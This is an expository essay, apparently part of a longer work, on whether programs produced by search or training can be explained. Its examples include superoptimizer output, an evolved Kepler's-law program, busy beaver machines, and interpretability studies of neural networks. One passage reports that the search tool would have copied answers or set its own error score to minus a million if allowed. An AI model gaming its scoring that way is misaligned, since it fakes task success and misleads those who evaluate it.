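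So design includes some search and checking too. But when a test fails, the superoptimizer discards the candidate and tries the next one, whereas Flint corrected a belief about the service and could apply the correction to the rest of the program.

### Searching for programs that people can read

The third premise describes how people usually set up a search, but they can instead restrict the candidates to programs that are easy to read. Flint discusses the work of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose laboratory develops methods that find the best short list of if-then rules for making a prediction. A person can read every candidate list, including the one the search selects.

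Flint admires this work but thinks it covers only things that people can understand on sight, like a hammer. A 3D printer is harder to understand by looking at it, but easy with a good manual. Flint would like computers to produce complex artefacts along with their manuals, and calls this an unsolved research problem. The third premise is therefore better read as a claim about searches that reward results alone.

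Massalin's search also selected for short programs, which helps a little because a reader has less to explain in four instructions than in nine. But the nine-instruction version probably followed the original program's comparisons one by one, whereas Massalin calls the logic of the shorter one "really convoluted". The superoptimizer's programs can be short and still hard to read, so shortness is not the same as simplicity in Flint's sense.

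### Structure that nobody designed

In support of the fourth premise, Flint asks readers to imagine going through all text files that contain a valid Python program. The vast majority would be a tangle, and it would take a very long time to reach one that a typical software company would accept. This is surely right, but hardly any of those programs would sort a list either. Only the programs that *pass the test* matter here, and a much larger share of those could have a good story.

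Rudin argues that a limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so many models will perform almost equally well, and a large enough group of them is likely to include at least one that people can interpret. Flint cites this argument with approval. It makes looking for an interpretable model worthwhile, but a search that stops at the first model that performs well may return one that people can't interpret.

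Massalin's results are more direct evidence, because the same short combinations kept appearing in different programs. The first two instructions of the sign program, which turn a number's sign into −1 or 0, also appear in a program for absolute values. Another combination selects one of two values. This program returns the smaller of two numbers, neither of them negative, which start in d0 and d1:

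| Instruction | Effect | 3 and 8 | 8 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub.l d1,d0` | Subtract d1 from d0 | d0 = −5, carry 1 | d0 = 5, carry 0 |
| `subx.l d2,d2` | Turn the carry into −1 or 0 | d2 = −1 | d2 = 0 |
| `and.l d2,d0` | Keep d0 if d2 is −1, otherwise clear it | d0 = −5 | d0 = 0 |
| `add.l d1,d0` | Add d1 | d0 = 3 | d0 = 3 |

The program calculates the difference, keeps or discards it, and adds the second number back. This explanation is simple and accurate, and it accounts for every line. Nobody had set the superoptimizer to look for reusable parts, but Massalin hoped to collect such combinations in a list from which people could assemble other short programs.

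Granlund and Kenner did something similar with their own results. They found that the IBM processor could carry out all 16 common comparisons in at most three instructions each, although some of its architects had led them to believe that this was impossible for many of the comparisons. They then added the sequences to the GCC compiler, with a description of what each one computes. For example, GCC could now add 1 to a number a whenever b is no larger than c, by subtracting b from c and adding the carry to a. On that processor, the carry is 1 when a subtraction does not have to borrow. The compiler can use such a sequence as a ready-made part. This is close to what Flint asks for, although people supplied the descriptions after the search.

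These recurring parts probably reflect the processor. It offers few short ways to turn a carry into something that can select a value, so programs that need to do this tend to do it the same way. Such structure can therefore come from the materials, without a designer. But the examples are tiny, and Flint's argument is about complex artefacts, for which trained networks are better evidence.

The longest program in Massalin's paper shows how hard it can be to separate the two sources. It converts numbers to ordinary binary from a format that stores each decimal digit in its own group of four bits. In this format, 42 has the same bits as the ordinary number 4 × 16 + 2 = 66. To convert two digits, the superoptimizer found a program that divides the first digit's part, here 64, by 8 and subtracts the result from the original number three times, which gives 66 − 24 = 42. This works for any two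 digits because each unit of the first digit contributes 16, and the program subtracts 6 of that, leaving 10.

Massalin then had the superoptimizer work on eight digits. The resulting program begins with the same six steps, but applies them to four pairs of digits at once. It then combines the pairs into two groups of four digits and joins the two groups. Massalin found it "most amazing" that the method for two digits had reappeared. But the program was too long for a single search to find, and Massalin had obtained it as three separate sequences. The division into stages that makes it easy to explain was therefore at least partly a person's work.

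## Can a program found by search be explained afterwards?

*Automatic programming, an example*, a forum post from 2012 or earlier, presents a program that nobody designed, most of which readers explained in the comments. A tool called Critticall made random changes to C code and kept a change if the program's score got no worse. The task was to predict how many days a planet takes to orbit the Sun from its nearest and farthest distances in thousands of kilometres, using the eight planets and Pluto as examples. The tool could not touch the true periods or the score. Otherwise, according to the post, it would soon have found a program that copied the answer or set its own error to minus a million.

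### Twelve lines about the planets

After several hours the tool had produced twelve lines of C. In Python, with new variable names and some lines merged, they amount to this:

```
def period(nearest, farthest):
    x = nearest + farthest
    x = x + x
    x = x + x
    x = x >> 12
    x = x - x // 12
    root = int(x ** 0.5)
    x = x | 12
    x = x * root
    x = x ^ 12
    return x // 12
```

The fourth line of the calculation removes the last twelve bits of x, which divides it by 4,096 and drops the fraction. The operation `x | 12` sets the bits worth 8 and 4 to 1, and `x ^ 12` flips them. For the Earth, the distances are 147,098 and 152,098, and their sum is 299,196. Doubling the sum twice and dividing by 4,096 gives 292, and subtracting a twelfth leaves 268. The square root of 268 is 16 without the fraction, the product of 16 and 268 is 4,288, and the result is 358 days.

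One reader thought nobody could look at this code and see Kepler's laws in it. Another complained that in the original "the variable names are all lies", since a variable called `aphelion` (a planet's farthest point from the Sun) soon holds something else, but still found one of the laws in a few steps, by renaming the variables, dropping the two bit operations and ignoring the rounding. If s is the sum of the two distances, what remains is:

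days = (11/12 × s/1,024)^(3/2) ÷ 12

This is Kepler's third law, which makes a planet's period proportional to its average distance from the Sun times the square root of that distance. The average distance is half of s, and the other numbers only convert the units.

The law also predicts that the shape of the orbit makes no difference as long as the sum stays the same. The post reports an error of 1.05% for Halley's comet, whose orbit is far more stretched than any in the examples. The errors for six asteroids are between 1.37% and 3.19%. These results are better evidence than the fit to the nine examples, which a table of nine stored periods would have matched perfectly.

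### The two lines left over

Readers put the bit operations down to overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the examples. One of them wondered whether the operations might instead be there to repair rounding errors. A calculation for all nine bodies suggests that both ideas are partly right:

| Body | True period (days) | Program | Program without `\|` and `^` | Formula without rounding |
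|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 88 | 89 | 86 | 88.0 |
| Venus | 225 | 223 | 210 | 224.7 |
| Earth | 365 | 358 | 357 | 365.3 |
| Mars | 687 | 687 | 680 | 687.0 |
| Jupiter | 4,332 | 4,335 | 4,298 | 4,336.7 |
| Saturn | 10,760 | 10,724 | 10,691 | 10,834.4 |
| Uranus | 30,799 | 30,471 | 30,470 | 30,801.2 |
| Neptune | 60,190 | 59,800 | 59,800 | 60,332.0 |
| Pluto | 90,613 | 89,453 | 89,386 | 89,873.6 |

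The `^` line changes the product by at most 12, and so the result by at most one day. The `|` line matters more. For Venus, the program rounds a root of 13.93 down to 13, which loses 6.7%, and then `|` raises x from 194 to 206, which restores 6.2%. Rounding down always makes the result too low and `|` can only make it higher, so the correction is in the right direction.

The size of the correction is accidental, though. If a planet's two distances add up to 219,000, which is 1.2% more than the sum for Venus, x is 196 and its square root is exactly 14. No correction is needed, but `|` still raises x to 204, so the program returns 237 days instead of the 229 given by the formula.

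These results assume ordinary whole-number arithmetic, and they don't match the errors listed in the post, such as 0.27% for the Earth. One reader's C compiler didn't reproduce the listed errors either. Keeping the fractional part of the root gives 366 days for the Earth, which would match the listed error, but 90 for Mercury, where the post lists no error. If the tool calculated in some other way, the `|` line may have had a different effect.

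Kepler's law also doesn't explain why the program doubles x twice and then divides by 4,096, when it could have divided by 1,024. It does this because the search rules kept the number of constants as low as possible, so the program used 12 for everything. Without the bit operations and the limit on constants, the tool later found a shorter program that gives the same results and divides by 1,024 directly.

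### The longest run of a five-state machine

Readers recognised Kepler's law in the code, a law that had been known for almost four centuries. For other programs found by search, people have had to work out the rule themselves.

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that works on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. It is always in one of a few states. For each state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a tape of zeros before stopping. The machine that runs longest is called the busy beaver. The busy beavers with one, two, three and four states run for 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps.

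In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine by computer search:

| State | If the cell is 0 | If the cell is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
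| E | stop | write 0, go left, enter A |

It stops after 47,176,870 steps. Marxen and Buntrock established this by simulating the machine, so at first people knew its result without knowing what it was doing. According to Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, the mathematician Pascal Michel proved in 1993 that the table is equivalent to a short rule on numbers:

```
x = 0
while x % 3 != 2:
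    if x % 3 == 0:
        x = (5 * x + 18) // 3
    else:
        x = (5 * x + 22) // 3
```

At certain moments, the tape contains a single unbroken row of 1s, and the machine is in state A on the 0 just to the left of it. The number x is the length of that row. It is 0 at the start and 6 after 15 steps. The whole sequence is 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284, which is the first to leave remainder 2.

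Formulas also give the number of machine steps. If x is 3k, getting to the next number takes 5k² + 19k + 15 steps, and if x is 3k + 1, it takes 5k² + 25k + 27. If x is 3k + 2, the machine stops after another 6k + 12 steps. For the fifteen numbers above, these add up to 47,176,870 steps, 64% of which are spent going from 7,366 to 12,284.

The rule explains how the machine can run for so long, but not why fourteen numbers in a row avoid remainder 2. Brubaker says about three rounds are typical for a random starting number. If all remainders were equally likely, only about one starting number in 290 would last as long as 0 does. The only known explanation for this is the calculation itself. But the search explains why the record holder is lucky, because people looked through millions of machines for the one that ran longest.

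### A proof about 181 million machines

Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping requires ruling out all the others. In 1990 the busy beaver researcher Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that an online community completed in spring 2024. An anonymous contributor called mxdys assembled it in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

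There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables, but the proof has to consider only 181,385,789. It fills in an entry of a table only when the machine first reaches it. For example, a machine whose first instruction is to write 0, go right and stay in state A will do this forever. It never uses the other nine entries, so this one case covers 794 billion tables. The proof also treats tables that differ only in the names of the states as the same.

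Machines that stop are easy to deal with, because one can run them until they do. For most of the others, the proof uses a set of situations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine stops, and can never be left once the machine is in it. Such a set is much like a loop invariant. The community wrote programs to search for these sets, and the programs settled all but 13 of the machines.

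Those 13 needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating itself only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. A third has a Coq proof of almost 7,000 lines, and Blanchard and colleagues describe the machine's behaviour as a disguised Gray code, a way of counting in which only one bit changes at a time. People were able to find these methods in the machines even though nobody had put them there.

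Some researchers had expected the longest-running machines to be "spaghetti code" with no simple description. According to Brubaker, the most notable machines with five or six states have all turned out to have fairly simple descriptions. This is encouraging, but the sample is biased, since a machine may become notable partly because someone has managed to describe it. The 2024 proof doesn't show that every five-state machine has a simple description either, because if a machine stops after a few thousand steps, running it is enough for the proof.

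### A known rule and an open question

People can also find the rule and still not know whether the machine stops. The six-state machine Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024, follows a rule that is as short as Michel's. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves that the machine stops if and only if the following program does:

```
x = 8
balance = 0
while balance != -1:
    if x % 2 == 0:
        balance = balance + 2
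    else:
        balance = balance - 1
    x = x + x // 2
```

The first values of x are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the balance after each is 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The program stops only if x has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even.

If coin tosses decided which numbers were odd, one could calculate the machine's chance of stopping. Let r be the chance that the balance ever falls one below its current value. Half of the time it does so immediately. Otherwise it first rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, which has probability r³. So r = ½ + ½r³, whose solution below 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At the start, the machine would have had a 62% chance of stopping. From a balance of 11, it would have to fall by 12, which has a 0.3% chance. Researchers have followed the program for 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, and the balance is now above 137 billion. Under the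 coin-toss assumption, the chance that it will ever fall to −1 would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

But x does not depend on coin tosses, and nobody has proved that its odd and even values stay roughly balanced. The Collatz program poses a similar difficulty, except that Antihydra has only one starting point. If Antihydra stops, a long enough run will show it, but no run can show that it never stops.

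BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 six-state machines as undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. One of them, Antihydra, was still open in early November. Progress on the other machines has sped up. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a clear increase in solved machines that September and attributes much of it to AI.

People arguably do understand Antihydra. They can say what each part of the table contributes and skip billions of steps. They can also predict that the machine would probably stop if even numbers added 1 to the balance instead of 2, because a balance that goes up and down by 1 at random eventually reaches −1. They lack a proof about a single sequence of numbers. The rule turned a question about an obscure machine into a very hard question about arithmetic.

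### Does an explanation have to exist?

A simple counting argument seems to show that most programs have no explanation much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2^(n−k) − 1 descriptions with fewer than n − k bits. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter. If k is 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand, whatever language the descriptions are in.

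The argument is correct about strings in general, but a search doesn't pick one at random. Suppose only 2¹⁰⁰ of the 1,000-bit programs pass some test. Then one can identify any of them by stating the test and a 100-bit number that gives the program's place in the list of those that pass. If the test is short to state, every program that passes has a description much shorter than its text.

Such a description need not explain anything. "The five-state machine that runs longest before stopping" picks out exactly one table (leaving aside mirror images and renamed states), but it contains nothing about rows of 1s or remainders. Michel's rule does explain the machine, even though it is no shorter than the table, which fits into 44 bits. The rule is useful because people can follow the run with it. The sign program from the last section also needed explaining, although it was already so short that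 nobody would want a shorter version.

Programs found by search may have explanations despite the counting argument, though passing a test doesn't guarantee one. A lot depends on the task. If the test is to reproduce a record of 1,000 coin tosses, almost any program that passes will have to contain the record in some form, and there is little else to explain. The planets' periods follow a law, so a short program can predict them, and the readers had something to find. But a program could also exploit a regularity in a way that nobody can follow.

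### Too large for any mind

Tychonievich thinks that this is the normal case. *Most algorithms are outside the scope of Computer Science* measures an algorithm by its "conceptual size", roughly the largest number of thoughts a person must have in mind at once while coming to understand it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Whatever tools for simplifying we have, there are algorithms of every conceptual size, without an upper limit.
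2. Every mind has a limit beyond which it can memorise or simulate an algorithm but not understand it.
3. There are more large things than small ones.
4. So most algorithms are too large for any mind.

Tychonievich argues that better tools don't change this, because simplifying is a kind of compression and the counting argument applies to it. A tool that makes some ideas smaller must make others larger, or else represent ideas that differ in meaningful ways as if they were the same. More people don't help either, since if neither of two people understands something, it is unclear what it would mean for them to understand it as a team.

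Tychonievich calls the support for the first premise "hand-wavy", and conceptual size has no exact definition. The point about compression is also weakened because an explanation can leave out differences that don't matter. Kepler's law, for example, explains infinitely many programs if one ignores how they round. As for teams, hundreds of people took part in the discussions behind the busy beaver proof, and different people worked out different machines. Perhaps none of them understands all 13 difficult machines. But that proof divides into separate cases, and Tychonievich's claim is more convincing for an algorithm that doesn't divide.

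Even if most algorithms are too large to understand, the ones people want may not be. Tychonievich acknowledges this and leaves open whether any problem that people can state has *only* solutions too large to understand. In the best case, there is always a solution that people can understand, although a random search might return a different one. In a milder bad case, the fastest understandable method takes about n^2.6 steps and an incomprehensible one takes n^2.5. In a worse case, researchers at a conference present a fast program for a famously hard problem and admit that they have no idea how it works. The program could even help produce a proof of its own correctness without the researchers learning how it works.

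In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argues that people could never fully understand a complete program for the human mind, if there is such a thing. Evolution might have produced it blindly. Cherniak estimates that it would contain about three million items, two million of them memories of particular events. At up to 60 pages for each item, it would be at least a hundred times as large as the ten million lines then planned for the American missile defence system.

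Size is only part of the problem. A computer disk is also huge, but one can test it by checking a sample, because its parts are alike and mostly independent. Cherniak expects the mind's program to have three other features that rule this out:

- Its parts are so interconnected that a mistake in one can spread to many others.
- It relies on shortcuts that are fast but sometimes wrong, so one can't check it against a standard of perfect correctness. Someone would have to decide which mistakes are acceptable, and that depends on what people need in countless situations.
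- It is a patchwork of special rules without a few general principles behind them.

The estimate of the size of the mind's program is very rough, and Cherniak assumes that the mind works by something like a program. Cherniak's argument also draws on a fact that has changed since the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas had seen correctness proofs only for programs of under 500 lines. People have since proved much larger programs correct, but this helps less with the mind's program because nobody could write its specification.

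Cherniak doesn't extend the conclusion to every very large program, and he leaves open the possibility that a simpler program with a different structure might be as intelligent as a person. Even for the mind's program, he expects that people can understand parts of the overall plan and any small piece they can cleanly separate from the rest.

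## Can a trained neural network be understood as a program?

A neural network is a program made of simple parts called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total, or 0 if the total is negative. With the weights 2 and −1 and the inputs 3 and 4, it passes on 2. The programmer decides how to connect the neurons, but training sets the weights, and a large network has billions of weights.

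### A search that follows a slope

Suppose a network has a single weight w, returns 3 × w for the input 3, and should return 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 3 and the squared error is 9. The slope of the squared error is −18, so raising w lowers the error. Training raises w slightly, for example to 1.18, which reduces the squared error to about 6.05, and then calculates the slope again. In a large network, one calculation gives the slope for every weight and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. This list of slopes is called the gradient.

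Training therefore keeps what scores well, as the superoptimizer does, and nobody needs to know why it does. But training uses the gradient to tell beforehand which small changes will help, rather than drawing complete candidates and discarding the failures. Even Critticall, which found the program for the planets, made its changes at random and checked them afterwards. The randomness in training comes mainly from the starting weights and the order of the examples.

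The gradient depends on results for the training examples, so the earlier calculation about passing tests by accident has to count every network that training could have reached. With 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, there could be 2³²⁰⁰⁰ candidate networks. Each doubling of the number of candidates requires 69 more tests, so about 2.2 million examples would be needed. The usual remedy is to keep some inputs aside and test the network on them after training. There is then only one candidate, so far fewer tests are enough.

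Some researchers describe training as natural selection among circuits, which are groups of neurons that do a job together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from this analogy in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* but came to think that the analogy assumes we already know what counts as a circuit, which is the hard part.

However training is best described, anyone can trace the computation of the trained network. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* says that people know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations produce the behaviour they see. Tychonievich's pupil could carry out every multiplication without learning why the network behaves as it does. Being able to trace a program is therefore not enough to understand it.

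### Everything the best Go program knows

In *Challenge*, DanielFilan (2021) set forum readers the task of learning everything about the board game Go that is encoded in the best Go program. The best public one was KataGo, which combines a trained network with a search through possible moves. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict how the program would respond to an opponent who copies its moves, without running it. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like it, without copying the numbers in its network.

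Donald Hobson objected in the discussion of the challenge that it isn't clear what "fully understanding" even a square root program would mean. It might require knowing the proof that Newton's method converges, and how fast, or only that five rounds seem to be enough. It might also require predicting every rounding error. A Go program adds two further problems. It may have memorised far more rules of the form "in this situation, move here" than anyone could read, and some of its moves depend on the random numbers used in training, so nobody can work them out from first principles.

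Filan agreed that "fully understanding" was unclear, but doubted that training produces just a huge list of rules. Filan would also accept an inexact description if it captured the relevant details, and would let people use a computer program if they had written it themselves.

Other participants asked whether anyone could meet the challenge without being as good at Go as the program. A person who could predict its move in every position could play those moves and be at least as strong. But an equally strong player may choose different moves, so playing as well as the program isn't enough to predict it. One participant compared this to the difference between matching a basketball star's statistics and copying everything the star does on the court.

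Perfect prediction is a poor definition of understanding. A second copy of a game-playing program predicts every move the first makes without explaining any of them. A person can also understand exactly how the program searches through millions of positions but still lose to it because they can't search that many. Filan thought that someone with all of the program's knowledge could probably play it on equal terms, but noted that the program can do more computation.

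Another participant suspected that much of the program's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that predicts who will win. The weights might have no pattern that allows a shorter description. If "it adds up 20,000 features" counts as understanding, the challenge becomes easier.

A weighted sum of features partly explains the program's evaluation of a position. If the features are recognisable, such as a group of stones that the opponent can't capture, the weights show how much each one contributed and how the evaluation would change without it. But nobody could keep all the weights in mind, and if understanding is a kind of compression, the sum provides little of it. The sum also doesn't explain why one feature should be worth twice as much as another, except that these weights predicted the winner best.

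The same participant offered chess endgame tables as an even clearer case. These tables give the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A computer makes them by working backwards from checkmate positions. What could it mean to understand such a table, beyond understanding how it was made? One reply was that the table is easy to understand in a "lazy" sense, because you can use it to answer any question of the form "is this position a win for White?" That makes it a good reference book, like the table of greatest common divisors, but a player who looks up the winning move may have no idea why it wins.

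### Understanding the training code instead

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording make a similar argument about neural networks in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects, together with its training procedure, in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network, and they conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be easier to understand than adult brains.

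This is surely right about which is easier, but the training code explains less about a network than the backwards method explains about an endgame table. The backwards method comes with a proof that every entry is correct. The training code only explains why the weights did well on the examples, not how they work, just as knowing why a search kept the sign program doesn't explain how that program works. Nearly the same hundred lines of training code could produce a network that recognises tumours or one that recognises dogs.

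Richard Ngo made a similar distinction in the Go discussion. In Ngo's view, the trained network contains a lot of knowledge about Go, but the procedure that produced it may contain none, just as the laws of physics contain no knowledge but produced people. Understanding the procedure may therefore teach someone very little about Go.

### Addition by rotation

People have worked out how the trained weights of at least one small network compute its output. The network adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37, since 150 − 113 = 37.

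There are only 113² = 12,769 pairs, so knowing the whole mapping is easy. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with about 3,830 pairs for training and the other 8,939 for testing. Networks in such experiments often get the training pairs right early but most of the test pairs wrong. Much later, their test scores improve suddenly, which researchers call grokking.

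Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing. It turns addition into rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the method in steps, which come down to these:

1. Choose a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. For each one, turn the input a into the angle A = k × a × 360°/113, and b into an angle B in the same way. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
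2. Combine them to get the sine and cosine of A + B, using the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, with the angle C, calculate cos(A + B − C) by a similar identity. This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Add up these scores over all the frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

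With k = 1, the number 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°. These add up to 477.9°, which is the same angle as 117.9°, the angle for 37. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle has the same effect.

One frequency would be enough with perfect arithmetic, but the right answer would win only narrowly. These are the scores for 100 + 50 with the frequency 14 alone, and with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 together:

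| Answer | Frequency 14 alone | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.967 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.395 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 2.590 |

With all five, no wrong answer scores higher than 53 does, so small errors in the weights don't matter. The margin is the same for every pair of inputs, because a score depends only on how far c is from the right answer.

The method also fits into a short program:

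```
from math import cos, pi

def add_mod(a, b):
    def score(c):
        return sum(cos(2 * pi * k * (a + b - c) / 113)
                   for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52))
    return max(range(113), key=score)
```

This version simplifies slightly, since it calculates a + b directly, while the network builds the angle from sines and cosines. But unlike the list of weights, it lets a reader see why it gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, including those not in the training set, and predict what would happen without some of the frequencies.

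Nanda and colleagues checked their account against the weights and the network's internal signals. They also removed signals at particular frequencies to see how the results changed. They found that the sudden improvement in test scores was misleading. During training, the network first memorises the examples, then gradually builds up the rotation method, and finally removes the memorised part. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the leftovers of memorisation act as noise that hides the general method until the last of these phases. People could watch the explanation gradually become true because training passed through many half-finished programs, whereas a random search could have jumped straight to a finished one.

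### What later work changed

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also used repeating waves and the same identities. Multiplication modulo a prime is similar to addition, because the numbers other than zero again form a single cycle, this time of 112 steps.

Training can also produce algorithms other than the rotation method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found a different algorithm in networks without attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input influences another. In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues describe networks that in effect take the midpoint of the straight line between a and b on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction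 halfway between the two angles, so doubling that angle gives the sum.

Taking the midpoint has a weakness that the rotation method lacks. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre of the circle and its direction is hard to tell, so that frequency contributes almost nothing. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on all 12,769 pairs and still differ in which pairs are difficult for them. Reading the training code beforehand wouldn't have revealed which method a network would use either.

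The first explanation also didn't show how the network multiplies cosines, as the identities in step 2 require. A neuron of the kind described above only adds weighted inputs and replaces negative totals with 0. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues explained this step for networks that use the midpoint method. Each neuron supplies the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral equal to the required value.

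### How short a proof does an explanation allow?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes to measure gaps like this in an explanation of a network by using the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Anyone can prove this without an explanation by running the network on every input, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof.

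Their networks pick the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. But if the network is known to give most weight to the largest number and then copy whatever it gives weight to, one can work out, for each possible largest number, the most weight the others could take from it and how far they could distort the output. If the distortion is always too small to change the answer, this proves the network correct on millions of lists at once.

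Gross and colleagues used 102 proof strategies to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the networks worked, and more faithful explanations led to stronger guarantees. A proof has to be judged on both its length and the strength of its guarantee, because the shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The main obstacle was that the weights deviate from the explanation in many small ways that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these allowances add up to a weak guarantee, even if the deviations mostly cancel out in practice.

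This measure has shown that some explanations that sounded complete were not. *A Toy Model of Universality* had extended the rotation idea to other operations, such as applying one rearrangement of several objects after another. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu and colleagues (2024) could not derive a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations of such networks. With their own, more complete explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For the other 55%, something was still missing from the explanation or the proof.

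A proof can be short without providing much understanding. The proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 explained very little, but it needed only six cases because the program was tiny. A short proof about a network with millions of inputs would probably have to use some fact about how the network works.

### Better than sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a different test, which requires good estimates instead of proofs. In *Competing with sampling*, which describes its 2025 work, ARC aims to predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

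The motive is to estimate the chance of disasters too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a second program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately takes about three million. The estimate is only as good as the explanation behind it. If two of the conditions in fact always occur together, the true chance is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

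ARC requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term it doesn't define formally. For example, suppose a rough argument suggests that a program's average output is 0, but the program returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs that someone tries. A person who relies on sampling would conclude that it probably always returns 1. A mechanistic estimate may count only those hundred inputs and must leave the average close to 0, because nothing known about the program's structure connects them to the other inputs. If the program does always return 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimate should change once somebody supplies it.

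Someone could cheat by writing an explanation that only states the average. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts, chooses the first at random, and asks for the average over the second. An explanation that only listed answers would then need one for each possible first part, which is far too many.

ARC reports methods that match sampling for some problems with random structure, such as estimating the size of the region that lies on a given side of each of many randomly placed boundaries. It also describes progress on networks with random weights and on small trained networks, but these are still far from language models.

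The larger difficulty for understanding is that no person has to understand the explanation. ARC expects that it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, with an algorithm to read it. Such an explanation would be very useful for safety, and it would meet part of Dellsén's requirement by representing what the outputs depend on, but nobody would grasp it. If it worked, people would have good reason to trust an estimate about the network, much as they trust a checked proof that is too long to read.

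### Does each neuron have one job?

Most researchers who study the insides of language models want explanations that people can read, which requires dividing the network into suitable parts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons, which seem the obvious choice, are not a natural unit for human understanding. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

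In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as a single job.

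Many apparent mixtures also make sense once you know how they arose. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would have taken it for a random mixture.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. Both times, it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

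The best evidence that such descriptions are more than labels is that they can be used to predict what activates a neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave another model written descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, the model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which someone who had only catalogued the neurons' past responses could not have done.

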